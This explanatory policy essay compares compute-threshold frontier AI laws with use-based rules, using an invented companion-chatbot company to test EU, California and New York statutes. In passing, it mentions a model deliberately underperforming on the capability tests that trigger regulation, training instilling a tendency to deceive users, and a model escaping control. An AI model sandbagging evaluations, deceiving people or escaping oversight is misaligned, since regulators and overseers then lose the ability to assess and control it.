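# Do frontier AI rules miss harms caused by small companies that build on others' models?

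## Who builds, adapts and sells an AI product

An AI product on someone's phone is usually the work of several companies. One trains the underlying model, another adapts it into a product with a name, purpose and price, and an app store or website offers that product to customers. Lawmakers who want to prevent harm from such products have to decide what duties each company should have. Some recent AI safety laws place duties only on the companies that train the largest models. These laws leave open what happens when the harm comes from a small company that builds on another company's model.

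Companion chatbots, which companies design for a continuing personal relationship with the user, are a good example of how the work divides. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as a large language model inside three layers: a persona, a store of memories, and a set of humanlike cues. Many companies sell them. The analytics firm Appfigures counted 337 companion apps earning revenue in mid-2025, 128 of which had launched that year.

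### From model to user

Dovecote is an invented companion app made by a company with six employees. It runs on a model from a much larger company, the model supplier. To train a model, the supplier adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. It then trains the model further to hold a conversation and to refuse some requests. By the end of this stage, the supplier has set the model's default behavior, including how it tends to answer someone who mentions suicide or asks for sexual role-play. The supplier does all this before Dovecote is built, so it has not seen any conversations with the app's users.

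Dovecote's company now builds a wrapper, a product that adds instructions, a persona, memory and an interface to someone else's model without changing the model itself. It writes a system prompt, a block of instructions that goes to the model with every message and that the user normally never sees. The company uses it to make the model speak as Wren, a 27-year-old painter who is fond of the user and hates goodbyes. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the company keeps past conversations in its own database and copies the relevant parts into each new request. It can also add typing indicators, an occasional "um", and pauses that imitate a person composing a reply. Rijo cites court documents from a 2024 case in Texas that list these cues at the companion company Character.AI.

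The same six people choose the age check and the price. Character.AI has a free tier and charges $9.99 a month for a better one. Fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe, according to Deepsee.io, which checks the quality of advertising space. Most companion companies therefore have to earn money from advertising or from a small minority of paying users, and both give them a reason to keep people talking.

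When a user writes to Wren, Dovecote's server sends the system prompt, the stored memories and the new message to the supplier through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software use another's. The supplier's computers run the model and return a reply. Both companies can in principle read the exchange, but Dovecote's company holds far more information, including months of conversation and the user's account, payments and stated age. The supplier receives only what each request contains, which need not include a name or an age.

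The supplier's terms determine how long it keeps even that much. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Some customers qualify for "zero data retention", and OpenAI then makes them responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its policies. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff cannot review the content under that arrangement. Automated checks still run, and OpenAI still keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse for manual review. Until recently, those checks assessed each interaction separately. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across related interactions and reports only the type and severity of a risk. This matters for companions because a user's growing dependence on Wren might not show in any single message.

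Either company can change how Wren behaves. Dovecote can rewrite the persona in an afternoon. The supplier can retrain or retire the model, filter its replies, or cut off Dovecote's access. But it cannot fix a weak age check, because that is in software it does not run.

The app store sees the listing, the downloads and any purchases through its own payment system. It usually does not see the conversations, which pass between the phone and Dovecote's server. It cannot edit Wren, but it can refuse to list the app until the company does. Much of what it knows about the product comes from the company, including the answers used to set the age rating. Deepsee.io found 306 companion apps on both Apple's and Google's stores, of which 106 were rated 17+ on Apple's store but open to minors under their Google rating.

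### Three ways to build

Dovecote's company called an API, so the supplier keeps the weights on machines it controls and can log and filter requests, update the model and disconnect customers. Some suppliers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves. The customer picks the examples, perhaps a few thousand romantic dialogues, but the supplier keeps the altered weights, so it is unclear which of the two has modified the model. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) names control of the weights as an important factor in deciding this.

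The company could instead download an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can copy, run and modify. It could then fine-tune the model and run it on rented servers, without any message reaching the company that trained it. That supplier cannot see what Wren writes, make Dovecote accept a correction, or switch Wren off. It keeps its license rights, but these are of little use unless it learns of a breach. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, links this loss of control to the lighter duties that EU law gives some open-source suppliers, with the burden shifting to whoever takes and deploys a model once it is released. Fine-tuning can also undo the supplier's safety work. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, give the removal of safety layers as an example of fine-tuning that significantly changes a model's risks.

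In an intermediate case, a hosting company runs an open-weight model and sells access to it by API. The host can then see the traffic and cut customers off, while the company that trained the model can do neither.

If Dovecote's company trained its own model, it would control the weights, persona, memory and price, and would have no outside supplier to limit what it did. Cost usually rules this out. In late 2024, Hacker and colleagues estimated that developing a model as capable as GPT-4 cost around $100 million, and called the estimate conservative. Smaller models cost far less. The companion app Replika grew out of a model that its founder trained on the messages of a friend who had died. Still, a company of six that wants fluent conversation has good reason to start from someone else's model.

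### Training compute, frontier rules and use rules

The expense of training matters legally because some lawmakers use it to decide whom to regulate. Their usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as one addition or multiplication. For a language model, a standard estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 8 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data thus takes about

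6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

Suppose Dovecote's company fine-tunes this model on 10 million tokens of romantic dialogue. Under the same formula, the fine-tuning adds 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of the original training compute. That may still be enough to turn a cautious assistant into Wren.

Frontier rules are laws that impose duties only on developers of the most capable or most expensively trained models. Lawmakers usually identify these developers by a compute threshold, sometimes together with a revenue test. The European Commission uses compute in this way but calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Frontier rules impose no duties on Dovecote's company. Its supplier may have some, in which case Dovecote's users benefit from whatever precautions the supplier has built into the model or the API. If Dovecote runs on the 8-billion-parameter model above,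 even that protection may be missing, because the model was trained with far less than the 10²⁵ FLOP at which EU law presumes a model to be among the most capable.

Use rules are laws whose duties depend on what a product does or whom it serves, regardless of who trained the model. A rule that companion apps must check ages would apply to Dovecote's company whether it called an API, fine-tuned an open-weight model or trained its own. Lawmakers have to define the use, and Rijo points out that California and New York both define companion chatbots by their function, so a seller cannot avoid the rules by marketing the product as something else. Lawmakers also have to reach far more companies. Only a few can afford to train a frontier model, whereas a Deepsee.io study covered 4,346 apps in the companion category alone. A legislature can adopt both kinds of rule, as the EU did in its AI Act.

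### Provider, deployer and developer

In ordinary speech, the company that trains a model is its developer, and a company that builds a product on it is a deployer. Hacker and colleagues use the words roughly this way, but the EU AI Act does not. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "provider" develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

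The Act also distinguishes models from systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. So the supplier is the provider of a model, and Dovecote's company, which trained no model, is the provider of an AI system. *Chatbot rules under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm Law & More, similarly advises businesses that a company that builds a chatbot on a third party's model and offers it under its own name will often be the provider, while one that uses a vendor's ready-made chatbot is usually a deployer.

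Dovecote would have a deployer in the Act's sense if, for example, a care home subscribed to Wren and offered it to residents. The care home would not need to understand or control the software. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), "authority" means responsibility for deciding to deploy a system and for how it is used. A person who talks to Wren at home for companionship is neither provider nor deployer. A company can be both provider and deployer, for instance if it builds an image generator and uses it to produce deepfakes.

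Reading "deployer" in its everyday sense assigns some of the Act's duties to the wrong company. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, and the Commission lists AI companions among the systems this duty covers. Dovecote, with its six employees, therefore has to build in the notice. How the companies divide the work also affects who supervises them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities are the main enforcers of this duty. The Commission's AI Office has jurisdiction only in limited cases, chiefly where one entity provides both the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine.

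Fine-tuning complicates the terms further, because it can make a company the provider of a new system without making it the provider of a new *model*. A company that modifies an existing generative AI system with new training data and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, and the Commission sets no minimum amount of compute for this. To become the provider of a new model, the company must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and the Commission says few modifications currently do. Dovecote's fine-tune used a millionth of the original compute, which is below the threshold by a factor of more than 300,000.

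Hacker and colleagues, who wrote before the Commission set that test, wanted the line to depend on risk. They would count a company as a developer if it strips out a model's safety layers, but not if it does standard fine-tuning. They criticized a Californian proposal that drew the line at $10 million of spending on fine-tuning, because a company can change a model's risks for much less. The one-third test seems open to the same objection, though it has the advantage that companies can usually tell in advance whether they meet it.

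Article 3 of the Act does not define "developer" separately. The Act's closest term for a company like Dovecote's is "downstream provider", which means the provider of an AI system that integrates its own or another company's model. Below, "small deployer" means, in the everyday sense, a small company that offers the public a product built on a model it did not train from scratch. Dovecote's company is a small deployer whether it calls an API or fine-tunes an open-weight model, even though EU law would call it a provider.

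### What "small" can mean

A company can have few staff, little revenue or few users, and software companies are often small by one of these measures but not another. EU law defines company size by staff and finances. The standard definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise is fewer than 250 employees and either annual turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million (European Parliament, 2026). The Council of the EU reports that the Commission defines the next size up, the "small mid-cap", as a company with fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added company-size definitions to the AI Act, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which lists no change to the meaning of "provider" or "deployer".

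Neither size category depends on the number of users. Appfigures put revenue in the companion category at $1.18 per download in 2025. At that rate, an app with 40 million downloads in a year would take in about $47 million, and its owner could still count as a small or medium-sized enterprise if it had no other large business.

Most companion apps earn far less. The top 10% take 89% of the category's revenue, which came to $82 million in the first half of 2025. If the same split held in that half-year, the other 300 or so apps averaged about $30,000 each. An app can earn little and still have many users, because so few of them pay. Character.AI, which has a free tier, had more than 20 million monthly users by 2026. If Dovecote had a million users, nearly all on the free tier, its company would easily qualify for an exemption based on staff or turnover, but might well not qualify for one based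 on user numbers.

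## The case for rules aimed only at frontier developers

Frontier rules would not cover Dovecote, whichever of these measures a legislature used to define a small company. The EU, California and New York have enacted such rules. Illinois has a statute that matches California's, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. Defenders of these laws mostly accept that the laws do little about companion apps or sexual imagery, and argue that this is appropriate.

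### The EU's two tiers

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into products. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure because it is typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. However, a model that can only transcribe speech is not covered even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is covered if it can do a wide range of tasks.

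Providers of such models must keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They must also give companies that build on the model documentation covering its intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy and how to integrate it. This duty helps Dovecote most directly, but it usually doesn't apply to a provider that releases its model free of charge under a free and open-source license. That provider must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, but Dovecote's staff couldn't learn from either how the model treats a distressed user.

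The Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute. The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold. Providers must test their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. All these duties also apply to models released under an open-source license.

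These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

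The one-third test for companies that modify a model depends on the original training compute, which Dovecote's staff might be unable to learn or estimate. In that case the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, unless the original model has systemic risk, in which case the modifier also takes on the stricter duties.

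A small company can also become a model provider without training anything. Suppose a six-person company obtains a model outside the EU from a supplier that has clearly ruled out use in the EU, then builds the model into an app and sells the app there anyway. Under its guidelines, the Commission would treat the company as the model's provider, and the company would have to provide documentation for a model it knows little about. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

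### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law's text, in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold, and a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains one. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

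Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, stating its release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who raise concerns about it. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, how the results affect whether they release a model, and how they secure unreleased weights. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Civil penalties under the chapter apply only to large frontier developers, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

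New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required a yearly outside audit. It also covered models made from a frontier model by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Amendments signed on March 27, 2026 removed all three provisions and adopted most of California's definitions, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Some differences from California's law remain. The New York State Senate's bill text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs.

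| | EU: general-purpose models | EU: systemic risk | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test | None | None | $500 million, for the heavier duties | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | None | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
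| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforceable from | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Both state laws define catastrophic risk the same way. A frontier model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Suppose Wren encouraged 200 lonely users to hurt themselves, on separate nights over two years. No single incident would have injured more than 50 people, so the harm would fall outside the definition even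 if Wren ran on a frontier model.

### How far a fine-tune falls below the lines

Suppose Dovecote's company now fine-tunes a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, on 100 million tokens of dialogue. The rule that compute equals 6 × parameters × training tokens gives

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

This is about 240,000 times below 10²⁵ and 2.4 million times below 10²⁶. If the supplier trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, it used

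6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The threshold is a third of the compute used to train the supplier's model, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 50,000 times as much as the fine-tune used. If the company could not find out or estimate the supplier's figure, the threshold would instead be a third of 10²³ FLOP, still about 800 times the fine-tune's compute. The supplier's own model, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is also below the EU's upper tier, so neither company would have to assess the model's systemic risks unless the Commission designated it.

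The number of parameters is the same in the original training and in the fine-tuning, so the one-third test depends only on the number of training tokens. Dovecote's company has 100 million tokens. To become the provider of a new model, it would have to train on more than 5 trillion, which is a third of what the supplier used.

The gap can also be measured in chip-hours. In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes a chip with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed on average. At this rate, the fine-tune would take 78 chip-hours, or about ten hours on eight chips. Training the original model would take nearly 12 million chip-hours, and training a model at California's threshold would take about 185 million.

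If Dovecote only calls an API, it uses no training compute. Wren's replies take some compute, but these thresholds do not count compute used to answer users.

American law is less clear about a small company that fine-tunes a model already above 10²⁶ operations. Both statutes count later fine-tuning as part of the original training compute, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them. However, the statutes define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. Dovecote's company used 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations of its own, so the natural reading is that it is not a frontier developer. Even if a court disagreed, the company's revenue would be too low for the civil penalties that apply to large developers.

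### Why defenders stop at the frontier

Defenders of these laws first argue that waiting for an AI-assisted attack before writing rules would be too late. The AI policy publication Transformer made this case in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written the month after California's governor vetoed an earlier frontier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The article focuses on "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models do not yet have but may soon develop, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. It proposes that developers test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities, and that the government restrict only the models whose results give cause for concern.

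*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, explains why developers may not see a danger coming. It reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then performance rose sharply at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article argues that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. For a weapon recipe, when it starts to work matters more than how gradually the model improved.

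Some of these risks also arise before a product exists. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that training might give a model a tendency to deceive people. Its users would have little ability to detect this and might be deceived themselves. Requiring Dovecote's six-person company to look for such a tendency would be useless, because API access doesn't let it examine the weights.

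Few companies can create risks of this kind, at least at first. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. According to the Institute's article, training compute identifies these companies fairly well because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider can in principle verify it afterward. Compute is also expensive, so a company that uses a lot of it can probably afford to comply. A lower threshold would cover far more companies and give regulators more to supervise. Only two models had passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017, but more than 200 had by the time of the article.

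California's legislature deliberately spared small companies in SB 53, writing in the law's findings that it wanted to address the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Transformer argues that if the law dropped thresholds and required every developer to test for dangerous abilities, the cost would be "a death knell for many startups". It adds that most of the thousands of tests would be on models that plainly posed no such danger.

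Arnold and Bernardo (2025), who work on AI law at the same institute but wrote in a personal capacity, go further in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. The groups they say lawmakers might exempt include small businesses and cheap, high-volume services that could not survive extra regulatory costs, such as "some chat bots", though they add that these groups should not always be exempt. The cost argument is convincing for biological-weapons testing, which Dovecote could not afford and has no reason to do. It is weaker for an age check or a response to suicidal messages, which cost much less and address things that could go wrong with Wren.

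Maldonado assigns the harms that frontier rules leave out to "a separate, but important, layer" of law that depends on how people use a system, and argues that adding privacy or discrimination to a frontier law would turn it into a "catch-all" and distract from the exceptional risks. Transformer concedes that compute thresholds are "poorly suited" to non-consensual sexual imagery and racial bias, and calls for other approaches to both. Arnold and Bernardo want frontier laws to state their purpose, partly so that no agency can stretch a law on extreme risks to cover "mundane online chatbots".

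The statutes fit this division of labor. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both state that their duties add to, and do not replace, those under other laws. SB 53 overrides new local ordinances only if they concern how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Neither law would protect Dovecote's company from a negligence claim or a consumer-protection case.

Still, the division works only if the other laws exist. Maldonado cites Colorado's statute and California's rules on automated decisions, and changes to Illinois's Human Rights Act. These laws deal mainly with decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. A companion chatbot that discourages its user from logging off makes no such decision, so California's and New York's companion chatbot laws would have been better examples.

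### Does compute identify dangerous models?

Some supporters of frontier rules think training compute is a bad way to define the frontier. Maldonado finds "no strong technical basis" for the current thresholds. The Biden administration introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first to do so. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule meant for a handful of exceptional systems would then cover a large part of the industry, including many models that were no longer exceptional.

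The compute threshold can also miss important models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by spending more computation on each question, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's threshold, which was also 10²⁶. Distillation, in which a company trains a small model to imitate a large one, raises a similar problem. The small model can keep much of the large one's ability, but the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the large model when it calculates the small model's total. New York's original law would have explicitly covered distilled models, but the amended version does not.

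Narrow scientific models may need very little compute to be dangerous. The Institute's article describes MegaSyn, a drug-design tool that researchers changed to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including some known chemical agents. The 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set a separate compute threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California and New York have no equivalent. Their definitions cover only models with broad training data and general abilities, so they would exclude a specialized tool like MegaSyn regardless of how much compute it used.

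Developers can also improve a general model cheaply after its main training run. According to the Institute's article, many methods, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, add as much ability as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some add more than a twentyfold increase would. A developer might therefore match frontier models while staying under 10²⁶ operations. Under SB 53, such a model is not a frontier model, so its developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it. The law was meant to make disclosure mandatory, but for this model it would be voluntary.

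Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the compute it spends on generating artificial training data, or on training runs that fail and have to restart. The Commission's guidelines partly answer this by counting the compute used to generate training data that the developer keeps private, but not the compute used in failed experiments in generating it. SB 53's definition does not mention artificial data. If states answer such questions differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another.

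Arnold and Bernardo, who defend compute thresholds, accept that spending more computation on each answer helps, but note that if two models spend the same amount, the one with more training compute tends to do better. The alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. Tests of ability give different results depending on who runs them and how, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the ones that trigger regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan, although they criticize compute thresholds, add that if discovering a dangerous property triggered the law, companies would have a reason not to look for one.

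This is a good argument for using compute as a first filter, which is all the Institute's article claims for it. The article calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and says it needs a way to be updated. But the argument does little to justify a fixed threshold. According to research the article cites, algorithmic improvements had been equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ about two and a half years later.

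The EU's rules handle this better than the American ones. The EU's upper threshold is one-tenth as high, and the Commission can change it without new legislation or designate individual models that fall below it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them. New York's new office does not have to recommend updates until 2028.

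### Regulating large companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this dispute by regulating companies rather than individual models. Under their illustrative wording, a frontier law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered companies would have duties for all their risky activities, whichever model is involved. A company could not escape the law by splitting a task among hundreds of small models, each below a compute threshold. The law could also address dangers that do not come from a model's properties, such as a foreign government stealing a poorly guarded algorithm or an employee sabotaging safety systems.

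Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI company is more like a bank than a drugmaker, because it keeps changing its systems and attackers keep finding new ways in. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the whole bank because its products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. Regulating the AI company would also remove the need to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. The company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found.

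A company might try to evade the rule by splitting its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to look through such arrangements, and that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious. They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier. They say a rule for the largest companies would still be necessary in that case, but perhaps not enough. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else.

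SB 53 partly matches Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. It uses a compute threshold to identify frontier developers, then requires the large ones to explain their internal governance and security as well as their models. But SB 53 defines "large" by revenue, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule uses research spending. A laboratory with no revenue could spend $2 billion a year on research and be covered by their rule without being a large frontier developer under SB 53.

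Their proposal would leave Dovecote even further outside the law, and they are wary of filling the gap with broad rules on how AI is used. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions about jobs, loans and other services, as a warning. They argue that a small business advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The example does not quite work, since by their own account the bill exempted business users that the federal government classes as small. Their broader worry that vague definitions can bring ordinary activity under regulation is fair, but it has less force against a rule about companion apps, which a legislature can define fairly narrowly. They also accept that some harmful uses may need new laws, and note that distributing child sexual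 abuse material is already a crime.

### Missed dangers and intended gaps

One complaint about compute thresholds is that they miss dangerous models, and it grows stronger as better algorithms reduce the compute a capable model needs. Legislatures can respond without giving up frontier rules by lowering the threshold, updating it regularly, adding capability tests, letting a regulator designate models, or regulating the largest companies directly.

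The other complaint is that thresholds do not reach intimate apps, and none of those repairs would fix that. To cover Dovecote's 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP fine-tune, the threshold would have to drop to about the compute needed to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 7 billion tokens. That is less than 1/2,000 of the compute at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, and it would still miss every app that only calls an API. The duties would also be the wrong ones, because Dovecote's company would have to publish how it handles the risks of biological weapons and stolen model weights but would not have to change its age check.

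In SB 53's findings, California's legislature said that smaller companies' models may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that the state may then need more legislation. The lawmakers were leaving room to correct a threshold that misses models capable of catastrophe. The findings do not mention companionship, therapy or sexual imagery.

Frontier rules might help Dovecote's users indirectly. Maldonado notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. A supplier that tests for manipulation might produce a model less likely to play a character who hates goodbyes. But this would protect Wren's users only if Dovecote's company chose that supplier's model and the safeguard still worked under the system prompt and after any fine-tuning.

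It is therefore unfair to call SB 53 a failure for doing nothing about companion apps, which it was not written to address. The argument that legislatures should enact *only* frontier rules is much weaker, because it relies on other laws to deal with the remaining harms, and those laws are not secure. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress replaced them with only a federal frontier statute, Dovecote's users would lose the state AI laws that defenders of frontier rules expect to protect them.

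## The case for rules aimed at how AI is used

Use rules are the state laws most likely to protect Dovecote's users. By September 2026, 12 states had passed such a rule for companion chatbots. The EU has gone further and, since December 2, 2026, has banned nudification apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Supporters of such laws argue that most of the danger in an AI product comes from the job a company gives it and the people it serves.

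### Why the use might matter more than the model

Suppose two companies rent the same model. One uses it to write catalog entries for a warehouse of spare parts, and the other, Dovecote, has it talk to users as Wren. A threshold based on training compute treats the two products alike because they run on the same model. But the same kind of error has different consequences in each. A customer gets the wrong bolt if the model invents a catalog detail, while a lonely user may act on something it invents as Wren.

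A system can also do great harm with hardly any computing power. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (Van der Geest, 2025) describes a fairly simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. Its inputs included income and dual nationality, and it wrongly flagged many people. The results included unjust debt collection, separated families and suicides. The case shows that a low FLOP count is poor evidence of safety. It is no guide to how often companion apps cause harm, because the Dutch algorithm helped officials make decisions about people, which Wren does not do.

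Compute thresholds also compare badly with those in other fields, according to Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). Doctors use a cutoff for low birth weight, and aviation has one for the risk of aircraft hitting obstacles near airports. These work because the quantity measured has a direct, well-understood relationship to the harm. Training compute is related to harm only if more compute makes a model more capable and greater capability makes it more dangerous, and both links are uncertain. Cohere argues that danger also depends on the training data, the safety work and the deployment setting.

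The company that chooses a product's purpose and audience knows the most about both. Dovecote's staff know that they advertise Wren to people who feel alone, that Wren's persona is written to hate goodbyes, and how many users have mentioned homework. The model's supplier sees only the contents of each request. A duty on Dovecote's company therefore falls on people who have the information and can rewrite the persona in an afternoon.

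I find no good answer to this from defenders of frontier-only rules, but it has a limit.

A company can know who its users are without knowing how to look after them, and perhaps none of the six employees has clinical training. Rules on use suit a small company best when they require something it can build or buy, such as an age check, a notice or a referral to a crisis line.

### Who wants use rules, and why

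Van der Geest, of the human rights organization ARTICLE 19, wants more protection than compute thresholds give. She would keep compute as one measure among several and add assessments of a system's effects on people and stricter requirements in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice. Cohere also warns that thresholds could draw safety work away from present harms. It trains and sells models, so it has a commercial interest in how lawmakers set those thresholds.

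Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, favor rules on how AI is used because they want lawmakers not to regulate model development. They write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups and stands to gain if those companies have fewer duties.

Appenzeller and Perault argue, in part, that it is hard to say what a model cost or who paid for it, because several companies often contribute to one model. For example, DeepSeek made a model by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on about a million worked examples of reasoning. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but they estimate that all the related research at the two companies cost closer to $1 billion. A regulator could defend either figure. They would rather use revenue, because a company earns it only after its product has succeeded with customers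 and can use it to pay for lawyers and audits.

Which companies the rules cover then depends on the revenue threshold. They suggest that a Texas proposal of $100 billion would probably separate start-ups from large companies, but object that a Colorado proposal of $5 million would catch too many start-ups. Companion apps take in far less than the first figure, and most take in less than the second. Rijo reports that 214 romantic and adult companion apps took in $162.8 million in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the average app takes in about $1.5 million a year, and all of them together take in about $326 million.

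The two camps agree that lawmakers should look at how AI is used, but the investors' version would leave Dovecote with no more duties than a frontier rule does. A revenue threshold makes more sense for some duties than for others. An independent audit might cost Dovecote's company more than it earns, while showing a crisis line's number costs almost nothing. A legislature can exempt small companies from the audit and still require them to show the number, which is roughly what California has done.

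### California's two laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. The law places its duties on the "operator", which is whoever makes the platform available to a user in the state. Dovecote's company is an operator regardless of how it obtained its model or how little it earns.

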